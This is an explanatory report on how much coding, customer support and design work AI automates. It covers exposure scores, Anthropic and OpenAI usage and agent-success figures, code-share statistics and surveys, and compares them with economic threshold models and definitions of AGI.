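# How much coding, customer support and design work AI has automated, and how close that is to proposed economic thresholds

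## What does it mean for work to be automated, and what is an economic threshold?

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) to do software development, customer support and design work that employers used to pay people for. Most of these products use large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write prose and code, or related models that produce images and video. Published figures for how much of the work AI does differ widely, often because they count different things. Economists have also built models in which, once AI does enough of the economy's work, growth speeds up, a public payment to every adult becomes affordable, or consumer spending falls. Whether the figures from these three fields are relevant to those models depends on what automation means in each.

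Software development covers writing, changing, testing and reviewing code. Customer support covers answering customers' enquiries by chat, email or telephone, mostly about refunds, bills, faults and lost passwords. Design covers graphics, images, video, website and app interfaces, 3D models and architectural drawings. Design is the loosest grouping of the three. Architectural drawings, unlike logos, have to satisfy building regulations, so success with logos is weak evidence of success with architectural drawings.

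### Tasks and jobs, automation and augmentation

Economists study automation by splitting work into tasks. A task is a unit of work within a job, such as answering a refund request or fixing a bug. A job usually combines several tasks, and an occupation combines jobs with different mixes of tasks, a distinction *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adopts from earlier literature. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call tasks "the building blocks of work" but concede that the concept is notional, since tasks can be defined broadly or narrowly. Handling a complaint could count as one task or as five: reading the message, finding the order, deciding, paying and replying. Any count of automated tasks depends on that choice. Many researchers therefore use an existing list from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Garg, Crosta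 and Baier (2026) took 18,797 tasks from it for *Global Automation Atlas*.

A task is automated when AI does it and a person at most checks the result. Augmentation means that a person still does the task, but AI makes them faster or better at it. In an example from Acemoglu and his co-authors, an electric cable stripper augments an electrician by speeding up an installation, whereas a robot that installed the cable by itself would automate the task. Technology can also create tasks, such as installing ethernet and fibre-optic networks. A count based on a fixed list of existing tasks leaves out this new work.

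With AI the line is less clear, because somebody usually looks at the output. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining a business question, fetching data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. When the data scientist asks an AI system for the report, the system fetches the data and runs the analysis before drafting it. Nobody inspects those two intermediate steps, so Demirer and colleagues call them automated. They class the drafting as augmented, because the data scientist reviews the draft. Under the looser definition above, drafting also counts as automated if the data scientist only checks the result. Two or three of the five steps are therefore automated, depending on the definition.

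Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, instead classifies conversations by how the user and Claude interact. A conversation is automated if the user hands over a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth, and augmented if the user learns, revises or asks for feedback. By that rule, 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai service in November 2025 were augmented and 45% were automated. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* gives the augmented share for February 2026 as 53%. These percentages are shares of conversations, some of them about coursework or private matters, so they don't measure how much of anyone's job is automated or augmented.

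### Five stages between a capability and a saved hour

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund, and the shop's developers learn that the checkout form rejects surnames with an apostrophe. AI can take over either task to five degrees. The last column of the table gives invented figures for a month in which the shop receives 1,000 enquiries.

| Stage | The refund enquiry | The software change | Share at the invented shop |
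|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do it | A chatbot with access to orders and payments could issue the refund | A coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code, could correct the form | 80% of enquiries |
| Someone tried AI on it | The shop routes the message to the chatbot | A developer gives the bug to the agent | 60% of enquiries |
| AI finished it | The chatbot closes the enquiry without passing it to a person | The agent delivers a change that passes the automatic tests | 40% of enquiries |
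| Someone accepted the result | The customer receives the right sum and does not write again | A reviewer adds the change to the live product | 30% of enquiries |
| Paid human hours fell | The shop pays for fewer hours of support | The shop pays for fewer hours of programming | 8% of hours |

To see why the percentage drops at the end of the table, suppose half of the 1,000 enquiries take a person 5 minutes each and the other half take 25 minutes, for a total of 250 hours of work. If the 300 enquiries that AI settles are all short ones, the shop saves 25 hours. If its staff then spend 5 hours checking the chatbot's replies, the net saving is 20 hours, or 8%. If they spend those 20 hours on difficult cases, the shop still pays for as many hours as before. Similarly, the developer may move on to the next bug. Each percentage in the table is an automated share of something, so a company could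 truthfully advertise the highest one.

Economists call the first stage exposure, meaning the share of tasks that AI could speed up or perform, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Garg and colleagues had a language model judge, for each of 124 economies, whether current technology could feasibly take over a non-trivial part of the labour in each task. The exposed share ranged from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Their measure covers robots and ordinary rule-based software as well as AI, so it does not isolate what language models can do. It does show that exposure depends on local conditions. For example, a chatbot cannot refund a purchase if the shop keeps its orders in a paper ledger.

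Exposed tasks also go unautomated because of where they fall in a sequence of work. In a model by Demirer and colleagues, a person checks only the last step of an unbroken run of AI steps. Adding a neighbouring step to the run requires no extra checking, although it raises the chance of an error. A human step in the middle splits the run in two, and each part needs its own check. AI-suitable steps are therefore worth handing over together when they are side by side, as in preparing a lecture, but may not be when they are scattered among human steps, as in tutoring a student. Demirer and colleagues also found that, among real occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI carried out fewer of those steps where they were more dispersed. A GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, which weakens the evidence, but the pattern fits the theory.

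Anthropic's data show that people often try Claude on tasks it doesn't complete. By November 2025, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, however, it succeeded on around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Anthropic therefore calculated "effective AI coverage", which weights each task by Claude's success rate and by how much of the worker's time the task takes. This changed the ranking of occupations. Data entry workers had some of the highest effective coverage even though Claude covered only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two takes up most of their day. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time. When Anthropic allowed for failures, its estimate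 of the gain in US labour productivity also fell from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year.

Those success rates are a year old, and newer models do better. The rates also have two limitations unrelated to their age. Claude judged its own success from the transcripts, so the rates don't measure whether a customer or reviewer accepted the work. Users also chose which tasks to bring, so the rates may overstate how well Claude would do on all the tasks in a job. Anthropic adds that the meaning of its coverage figures depends on how often a conversation replaces work a person would otherwise have done.

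Falling hours have the opposite weakness as evidence, because employers cut jobs for many reasons. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. The cut reduced paid hours, but only a record of which tasks AI took over could confirm his explanation.

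### Bottleneck tasks

Large savings on some tasks may do little for total output, because output also depends on the other tasks. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. If it is above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits total output even when the other is plentiful.

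A car is an example of the second kind. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that some parts of a car could probably withstand 300 miles per hour, but the weaker parts limit its speed. A better engine won't make the car faster if the tyres can't withstand the extra speed. In an economy, a bottleneck task plays the same role as the tyres: nobody has automated it, and it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

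Suppose a product needs two tasks equally, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, and output starts at 100. If AI makes the first task ten times as productive and the second doesn't change, output rises to about 182. If the first task becomes free and unlimited, output rises only to 200. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that this holds generally. When the elasticity is below 1, a single task can limit total output even if every other task is unlimited. They call such limiting tasks "weak links".

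Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion almost instantly. The shop's developers could run into the same problem, since a coding agent that writes ten changes a day is of limited use if the team's reviewers can read only three.

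Economic models make different assumptions about how tightly tasks constrain one another. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who are interested in workers' spending, assume in the basic version of their model that tasks substitute for one another perfectly, so no bottleneck arises in that version.

### Thresholds and their units

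An economic threshold is a level of automation or productivity beyond which a model predicts that the economy behaves differently. The proposals belong to three families:

- Growth models concern how much automation it takes for economic growth to accelerate or, in the extreme case that Jones and Tonetti simulate, to explode once machines take over the last bottleneck tasks.
- Public-funding models concern how productive AI must become before a government could pay for a large transfer to everyone out of the income AI generates, a question that Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, works out for the United States.
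- Consumer-demand models, such as the one in *The AI Layoff Trap*, concern firms that replace so many workers that the lost wages shrink the sales on which all of them depend.

The papers also use different units. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the share of tasks automated, which in their model equals the share of the workforce that firms lay off. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, use the share of local service firms that keep full human teams working alongside AI. They find that the same technology can support two stable outcomes: every firm keeps its team, or every firm automates. Nayebi holds the share of automatable tasks fixed and states the threshold as the ratio of AI's productivity on those tasks to that of earlier automation.

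The share of work automated and the productivity multiple can change independently. The automated share rises if the shop's chatbot learns to handle warranty claims as well as refunds, but if it handles the same refunds at a tenth of the cost, productivity rises while the share stays the same. A 40% share of closed enquiries is therefore not comparable with a threshold of, say, five times today's productivity. Even when the units match, the comparison needs care, because the models mostly describe a whole economy or sector, while the chatbot works in one department. A threshold is also not a prediction of when AI will reach it. Nayebi presents his as a stress test of institutions and explicitly says it does not forecast the timing.

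### Milestones set by definition

Some milestones are not based on a model. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing that definition against data requires deciding whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether "outperform" means better work or merely cheaper work. Economically valuable work also changes over time. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. The five stages also affect when an observer would declare AGI. Someone who counts what AI could do might declare it years before someone who counts the work employers have handed over.

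OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, made this a practical problem. For years it included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from the charter's wording and quotes a December 2024 press report on an undisclosed agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is measurable, but it doesn't measure how much work AI does. A company could earn $100 billion from tools that only augment workers, and AI could do most of the world's work while competition kept its makers' profits low.

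In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, but the panel would still need a rule for what to count. On 26 April 2026 the company's chief executive restated in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, without defining AGI or saying how to measure it. The next day OpenAI (2026) published amended terms with Microsoft, under which its revenue-share payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

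## How is the automated share of work measured?

The automated share of work is the amount AI did divided by the total, and it can change a lot depending on the unit used to measure work. Suppose the online shop with the broken lamp has 100 tasks in one week: 60 support enquiries, 30 software changes and 10 product page designs. The table gives invented figures for how long each task takes a person, what that person earns, and what AI achieved.

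| Work | Tasks | Hours per task | Pay per hour | AI finished | Customer or reviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support enquiries | 60 | 0.25 | $20 | 54 | 40 |
| Software changes | 30 | 1.5 | $60 | 5 | 4 |
| Designs | 10 | 4 | $50 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a shop has 100 tasks that would take people 100 hours and earn them $5,000 in wages. AI completes 60 of the tasks, but most of those are 15-minute enquiries paid at the lowest rate. The automated share is then 60% when measured by tasks, lower when measured by hours, and lower still when measured by wages.

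| Counted by | All work | AI finished | Accepted | Share finished | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 60 | 44 | 60% | 44% |
| Hours | 100 | 25 | 16 | 25% | 16% |
| Wages | $5,000 | $920 | $560 | 18% | 11% |

The shop could also divide the 44 accepted results by the 60 tasks that AI finished and report a success rate of 73%. That figure would be correct, but it excludes the 40 tasks that AI didn't finish.

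The best way to measure the automated share of work depends on what the measure is for. A manager planning next month's staffing would count hours. Growth models weight each task by what the economy spends on it, so wages are the closest measure for them. Counting tasks is often easiest, but it gives a password reset the same weight as a new checkout page.

Researchers estimate the automated share of work from ratings of task lists, records of how people use AI, surveys, and tests of finished work, because nobody records the length, pay and outcome of every task in a real economy. Each of these sources covers only part of the table above.

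### Exposure scores

To build exposure scores, researchers have people or language models rate each task on the O\*NET list, then average the ratings for each occupation. The scores don't measure actual use, so they are usually too high if read as the share of work that is automated.

In 2025, Arnon published scores of this kind in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. He put exposure at 75.5% of tasks in office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives; 62.6% in computer and mathematical occupations, which include software developers; and 45.8% in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Architects are in the architecture and engineering group, at 40.7%. These groups are much broader than the three fields, so the figures are only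 a rough guide to them.

Arnon started with ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which several other exposure studies also use. The ratings group tasks by the share of each task that AI could complete at high quality. Arnon scored a task zero if AI could do less than half of it, 70% if AI could do between 50% and 90%, 95% if it could do between 90% and 99%, and 100% if it could do everything. He then averaged the scores across each occupation's tasks. A group of jobs can therefore score 75.5% because AI could do most of the work in many of them, even if it could fully do very few. Arnon estimates that AI could fully do only about 1% of US jobs without significant human oversight.

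These cut-offs greatly affect the estimate. Acemoglu used the same ratings in 2024, but he left out tasks in the 50–90% band and gave less weight to those in the 90–99% band. He estimated that 20% of US gross domestic product (GDP) was exposed, while Arnon estimated 40%. When Arnon also gave some weight to tasks that AI could do less than half of, the figure rose to 48%.

Arnon assumes that it will eventually be profitable to automate only 23% of exposed tasks, equivalent to just under 10% of current GDP. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, a George Washington University working paper, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) object to applying the 23% figure to all tasks. It comes from a study of computer vision, where firms must first buy cameras and custom hardware. For purely digital tasks, firms already have the equipment, and the obstacles are output quality and fitting AI into existing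 workflows. Most software, support and graphic design work is digital, so 23% is probably too low for these fields.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga built a stricter classification. They split the O\*NET tasks into 23,850 smaller activities, because an entry such as "diagnose and repair heating systems" combines reasoning with physical work. Three language models then rated each activity on the reasoning it demands, the physical contact it involves, and the legal or professional rules that restrict who may do it. They weighted the activities by the working time Americans spend on them.

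Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that 40.2% of US labour time is spent on activities that are within AI's reasoning ability, are purely digital and face no professional or legal barrier. If only activities that follow a complete written procedure count, the share falls to 16.2%. Issuing a refund under a fixed returns policy would meet that narrower test, but deciding whether to make an exception for a loyal customer would not, because it requires judgement. The models' ratings often differed on whether an activity required judgement or only following a procedure. This distinction accounted for 47% of their differences over reasoning level and affected 18% of all activities. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider these differences harmless because AI can help with both kinds of activity, but they matter more to anyone relying on the 16.2% figure.

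This 40.2% and Arnon's 40% measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. Arnon's figure is a share of labour income and covers work that AI could do itself. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga asked what it would take for AI to cut a worker's time on a task by at least half. If AI halved the time spent on everything within their 40.2%, it would save about 20% of working hours, and a person would still be involved in all of those tasks.

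The *Global Automation Atlas* separates replacement from assistance more explicitly. Garg and colleagues sort tasks into four levels: no credible automation, assistance that barely reduces labour, partial automation, and extensive automation. They count only the top two as exposed. On average, 57% of tasks in North America are exposed, counting robots and ordinary software as well as AI, but only 17% reach the top level. Of the exposed tasks, 38% suit replacement only and 9% suit assistance only. In the remaining 53%, the technology could either replace or assist workers, depending on how firms organise the work. The atlas's *Country Story* for the United States lists customer service among the most exposed occupations.

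Exposure scores can also be too low because the task list and the assumptions about what AI can do go out of date. O\*NET still lists "mark up, paste, and assemble final layouts" as a task for graphic designers, according to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. They add that Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to imagine a text-only model that could take in about 2,000 words. Current models also process images, run code and use other software. For computer and mathematical occupations, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga classify 84% of tasks as purely digital and within AI's reasoning ability, compared with Arnon's 62.6%.

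A 2026 comparison of seven leading exposure measures, cited by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, found that the measures agreed least about the most exposed occupations. Programming and customer service rank high on most such measures, so their scores are among the less reliable.

### Usage records

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do. The most detailed public record of this is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. Anthropic samples conversations and matches each one to an O\*NET task and one of five interaction types.

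Two of these types count as automation: "directive" conversations, such as a request to translate a document, and "feedback loops", in which the user also asks for a correction, such as making an email more casual. The other three count as augmentation: working through successive versions with Claude, asking it to check something, and asking it to explain something. A feedback loop is hard to distinguish from working through versions, since both involve follow-up messages.

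Anthropic reports separately on Claude.ai, its chat product, and on its application programming interface (API), which businesses and developers use to connect Claude to their own software. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the chat figures up to November 2025, and the August values are calculated from the changes it reports. *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (Business Data Solutions, 2026), an unofficial summary, gives the chat figures for February 2026. The 77% figure for the API comes from Anthropic's September 2025 report.

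| Sample | Chat: automated | Chat: augmented | API: automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | Still the majority |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Down sharply |

The chat series shows no strong trend. The jump in August 2025 came mainly from directive conversations, which rose from 27% to 39% of the total and then fell to 32% in November. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. They still saw an underlying rise in automation, because November's share was above that of January 2025. The February 2026 share is only three points above that January figure, which is weak support for their view.

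The fall in the automated share of API traffic is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic (2026), coding had been moving from the chat product to Claude Code, its coding agent, whose traffic passes through the API. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. PPC Land attributes the fall to this kind of change in classification. If that is right, the share could fall even while developers hand over more of their coding.

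As of mid-November, Anthropic's index page still listed June 2026 as its last update. The main text of the June edition gives no new overall split between automated and augmented use, but it shows how much the split depends on the product. The median chat session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth (counting sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work), while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Anthropic found that the requests were similar, so the same piece of writing can count as augmented in chat and automated in Claude Code.

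In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were for coursework, so fewer than half were for work. A work conversation can also replace two minutes or two days of someone's time. Users are also unrepresentative of US workers, since about 35% of conversations involved computer and mathematical tasks, while those occupations make up about 4% of US employment.

The largest problem is that the automated share of conversations leaves out work done without Claude. Suppose the shop's staff bring 10 of their 100 tasks to Claude, hand over 5 completely and do the other 5 with its help. Automation then accounts for half of their conversations but only 5% of their tasks. If they start asking Claude for advice on 10 more tasks, the automated share of conversations falls to 25%, even though the amount of automated work hasn't changed.

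Anthropic's observed-exposure measure partly addresses this by going back to the task list and calculating the share of each occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that Claude covered 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while language models could in theory do 94%. According to Anthropic, customer service representatives have a high score because companies already use the API to automate billing and payment support.

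A task can count as observed even if people still do most of it without AI, which makes the measure overstate the automated share. Leaving out work done with other companies' models has the opposite effect. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a 2025 estimate by Levine, based on about four million Claude conversations, that AI was automating or augmenting 23.7% of tasks, weighted by wages. Since that total includes augmentation, the automated share must be smaller.

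Hours of AI activity seem closer to hours of human work, but they are also a flawed measure. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. AI would account for 86% of the combined hours, but not necessarily 86% of the work people used to do, because an agent can spend an hour on something nobody would have paid a person to do, and many agents can run at once. People also have to deal with the output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck. The figures are Anthropic's own, and few employers use AI so heavily.

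### Surveys of workers and firms

Unlike usage records, surveys can include people who don't use AI. They typically count the workers or firms that report using it and divide by all workers or firms. A study by Bick and colleagues, cited by Arnon, found that 26.4% of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024. It used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online household survey designed to match the US government's labour force survey. That result is two years old and too early to reflect the spread of AI agents. For comparison, Arnon finds that major workplace technologies have usually reached 40–50% of workers by the end of their first decade.

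The share of workers who use AI is much larger than the share of hours in which they use it. If each of the 26.4% of workers who used AI had used it for one hour in a 40-hour week, that would be about 0.7% of all working hours. At eight hours each, it would be about 5%. A survey therefore has to measure time as well as use. Even then, people are mostly still working during the hours they use AI, so the result can't be treated as the share of work that is automated.

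Firm size causes a similar problem in surveys of firms. Official surveys, such as the US Annual Business Survey and those that Eurostat publishes for Europe, ask businesses which technologies they use. If one firm employs 910 people, nine others employ ten each, and only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 10% of firms but 91% of employment. Neither percentage shows whether the large firm uses AI for one newsletter or for its entire support desk. Arnon tracks cloud computing with the employment-weighted percentage, which suits a service that a whole company shares but would be more misleading for a tool that only one department uses.

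A few surveys ask directly about tasks. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. Their answers were generally higher than the observed-exposure measure for their occupations. People with at least 15 years of experience gave figures roughly ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Experienced workers may know more about the difficult parts of a job or do more of them. The question was about what AI could do, so the answers are another form of exposure score. The sample was also unusual, since about 30% of respondents had computer and mathematical jobs.

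Questions about job cuts can miss a fall in paid hours, because an employer that leaves vacancies open pays for fewer hours without dismissing anyone. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Interviews at one supplier's customers can't show how common this pattern is, but they suggest that surveys should ask about hiring as well as layoffs.

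### Finished work and companies' own figures

The remaining evidence comes from tests in which researchers give AI a set of tasks and calculate an acceptance rate, the share of results that a professional or client judges good enough. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects, and researchers at MIT have asked workers to evaluate AI's output on tasks from their own fields. Such tests check quality, which most usage records and surveys do not, but their results apply only to the tasks in the sample. They can overstate AI's ability when they supply complete instructions, because that leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants. Tests that don't let a person correct small mistakes can understate it.

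Companies also publish operating figures, such as the resolution rate of a support chatbot or the proportion of code that AI wrote. These describe real work, but the company chooses what to count and what to divide it by. For example, the invented shop could advertise that AI closes 90% of its support enquiries, even though all 60 enquiries would take only 15 of its 100 hours of work.

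## How much software development is automated?

Software companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes more than 80%. These shares are weaker evidence of automation than they look, because writing code is only part of developing software and companies count code in different ways.

### The share of code that AI writes

Developers keep a product's code in a repository, and each saved set of changes is a commit. To add a change to the shared version, a developer usually opens a pull request, asking colleagues to review the change. If they approve, somebody merges it. A company can count AI's contribution at any of these points, in characters, lines or whole functions.

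In June 2024, Google engineers reported that AI wrote about half of all code characters. They counted accepted autocomplete suggestions as a share of those suggestions plus manually typed characters, excluding pasted code. That October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. These figures predate the wide use of coding agents, so the current shares are probably much higher.

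Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a newer, more clearly defined figure. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that ordinary programs generated automatically.

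The best independent estimate for code written outside the AI companies comes from Daniotti and colleagues' *Who is using AI to code?* (2025). The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and ran it on 80 million commits by 200,000 developers to open-source Python projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They estimate that AI was writing 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors by December 2024. Newer GitHub users relied on AI more than long-time users did. The study covers only public Python code, and a classifier can mistake tidy human code for AI-generated code.

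In late 2024, Claude's share of Anthropic's code was supposedly in the low single digits, while AI wrote nearly a third of American Python functions on GitHub. Engineers at an AI company probably didn't use AI so much less than the average contributor. More likely, Anthropic's tracking missed code that engineers pasted in from a chat window, whereas the classifier analyzed the finished code however it got there. If so, part of the steep rise in Claude's share since then comes from engineers letting Claude edit files directly instead of pasting in its code.

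AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. If a developer writes 100 lines by hand and an agent adds 400, AI's share is 80% even though the developer wrote as much as before. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If 20% of that code wasn't Claude's, that portion would be 1.6 times the total 2024 output, and if 10% wasn't, it would be 0.8 times. These figures don't measure how much people typed, because code that isn't Claude's includes automatically generated code. One Anthropic employee had written no code personally for about five months.

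Code output has also risen sharply outside Anthropic. GitHub recorded roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic.

### Why written code is not finished software

If an online shop's checkout form rejects surnames with an apostrophe, the fix may be a single line of code. Before anyone writes it, someone has to notice the problem and decide whether the form should also accept accents and hyphens. Afterwards, someone has to check that the payment company's system accepts the same names, review the change, release it and deal with whatever breaks. An agent can do several of these steps, but counting lines of code measures only the writing.

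The gain from writing code faster depends on how much of a developer's time goes to writing code. If that share is *p* and AI makes writing code *s* times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* at 40% and *s* at ten, the developer works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the developer would work only about 1.7 times as fast. For a developer to work four times as fast, AI would have to eliminate three-quarters of the working time, which is implausible unless it also takes over testing, debugging and other steps.

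Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once its staff began to produce more code. The company now has Claude read every proposed change before anyone can merge it. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude.ai. That result is useful because skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, but Claude would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

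Releases, the versions of a program that its developers publish for others to use, are closer to finished output than lines of code are. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who measured AI's effect at successive stages of software production. They found that AI use increased the number of lines more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of GitHub releases. This count could understate the gain if each release now contains more.

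Estimates of productivity at the AI companies are also well below the growth in code. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the likely gain at less than twofold even if AI writes 90% of the code, on the grounds that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, also considers it difficult to infer research productivity from code output.

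Some of the extra code is valuable but doesn't replace work that people would have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites them as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so automating them did not save the company four years of wages.

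Agents also do work other than writing code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the output of the company's researchers' coding agents into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output of all six kinds grew between January and August 2026. Technical help and monitoring of training runs (the long computations that produce a model) grew notably, and one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

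### Tasks that agents finish unaided

Counting completed tasks avoids most of the problems with counting lines. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which updated its account of its own research staff in November 2026 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Tasks that researchers handed to agents | Completed without human intervention |
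|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% from August to mid-October |

These figures are all estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks were dropped and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 70, the true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

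The November figures also leave out successes that involved human intervention, which makes a large difference. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A success rate that included those tasks would measure what a researcher and an agent can do together, so the November figures come much closer to measuring automation.

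The other difficulty is that researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI acknowledges that their choices may have changed since March. The last two rows of the table suggest how large this effect could be. A researcher who gave agents one monitoring task for every four serving tasks would see a success rate of about 36%. With equal numbers of each, the same agents would succeed 52% of the time. Better task selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since success increased in both time bands and newer models do better on most other tests, but these figures aren't enough to separate its effect from that of better agents.

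Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so 46% also isn't the automated share of OpenAI's research work. If researchers hand over 60 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks, agents finish about 28 of the 100 alone, and if they hand over 20, agents finish about nine. The tasks researchers keep are probably harder for agents on average, because researchers have a reason to do the harder ones themselves. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that interviewees at OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

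The Rundown AI also describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, a respondent who is indifferent to that trade thinks agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This rough estimate is much closer to Redwood Research's guess than to the fourfold median at Anthropic.

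In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic introduced an index meant to measure Claude's share of all AI research and development at the company, including work that nobody handed to Claude. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a six-level scale, from no involvement to complete autonomy.

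By August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so the 26% is closer to a share of hours than any of OpenAI's figures. It slightly overstates automation, because a person may still do a small part of a task that Claude leads. Claude also supplied the ratings, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses the related question of whether such help speeds up AI progress, relied on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted.

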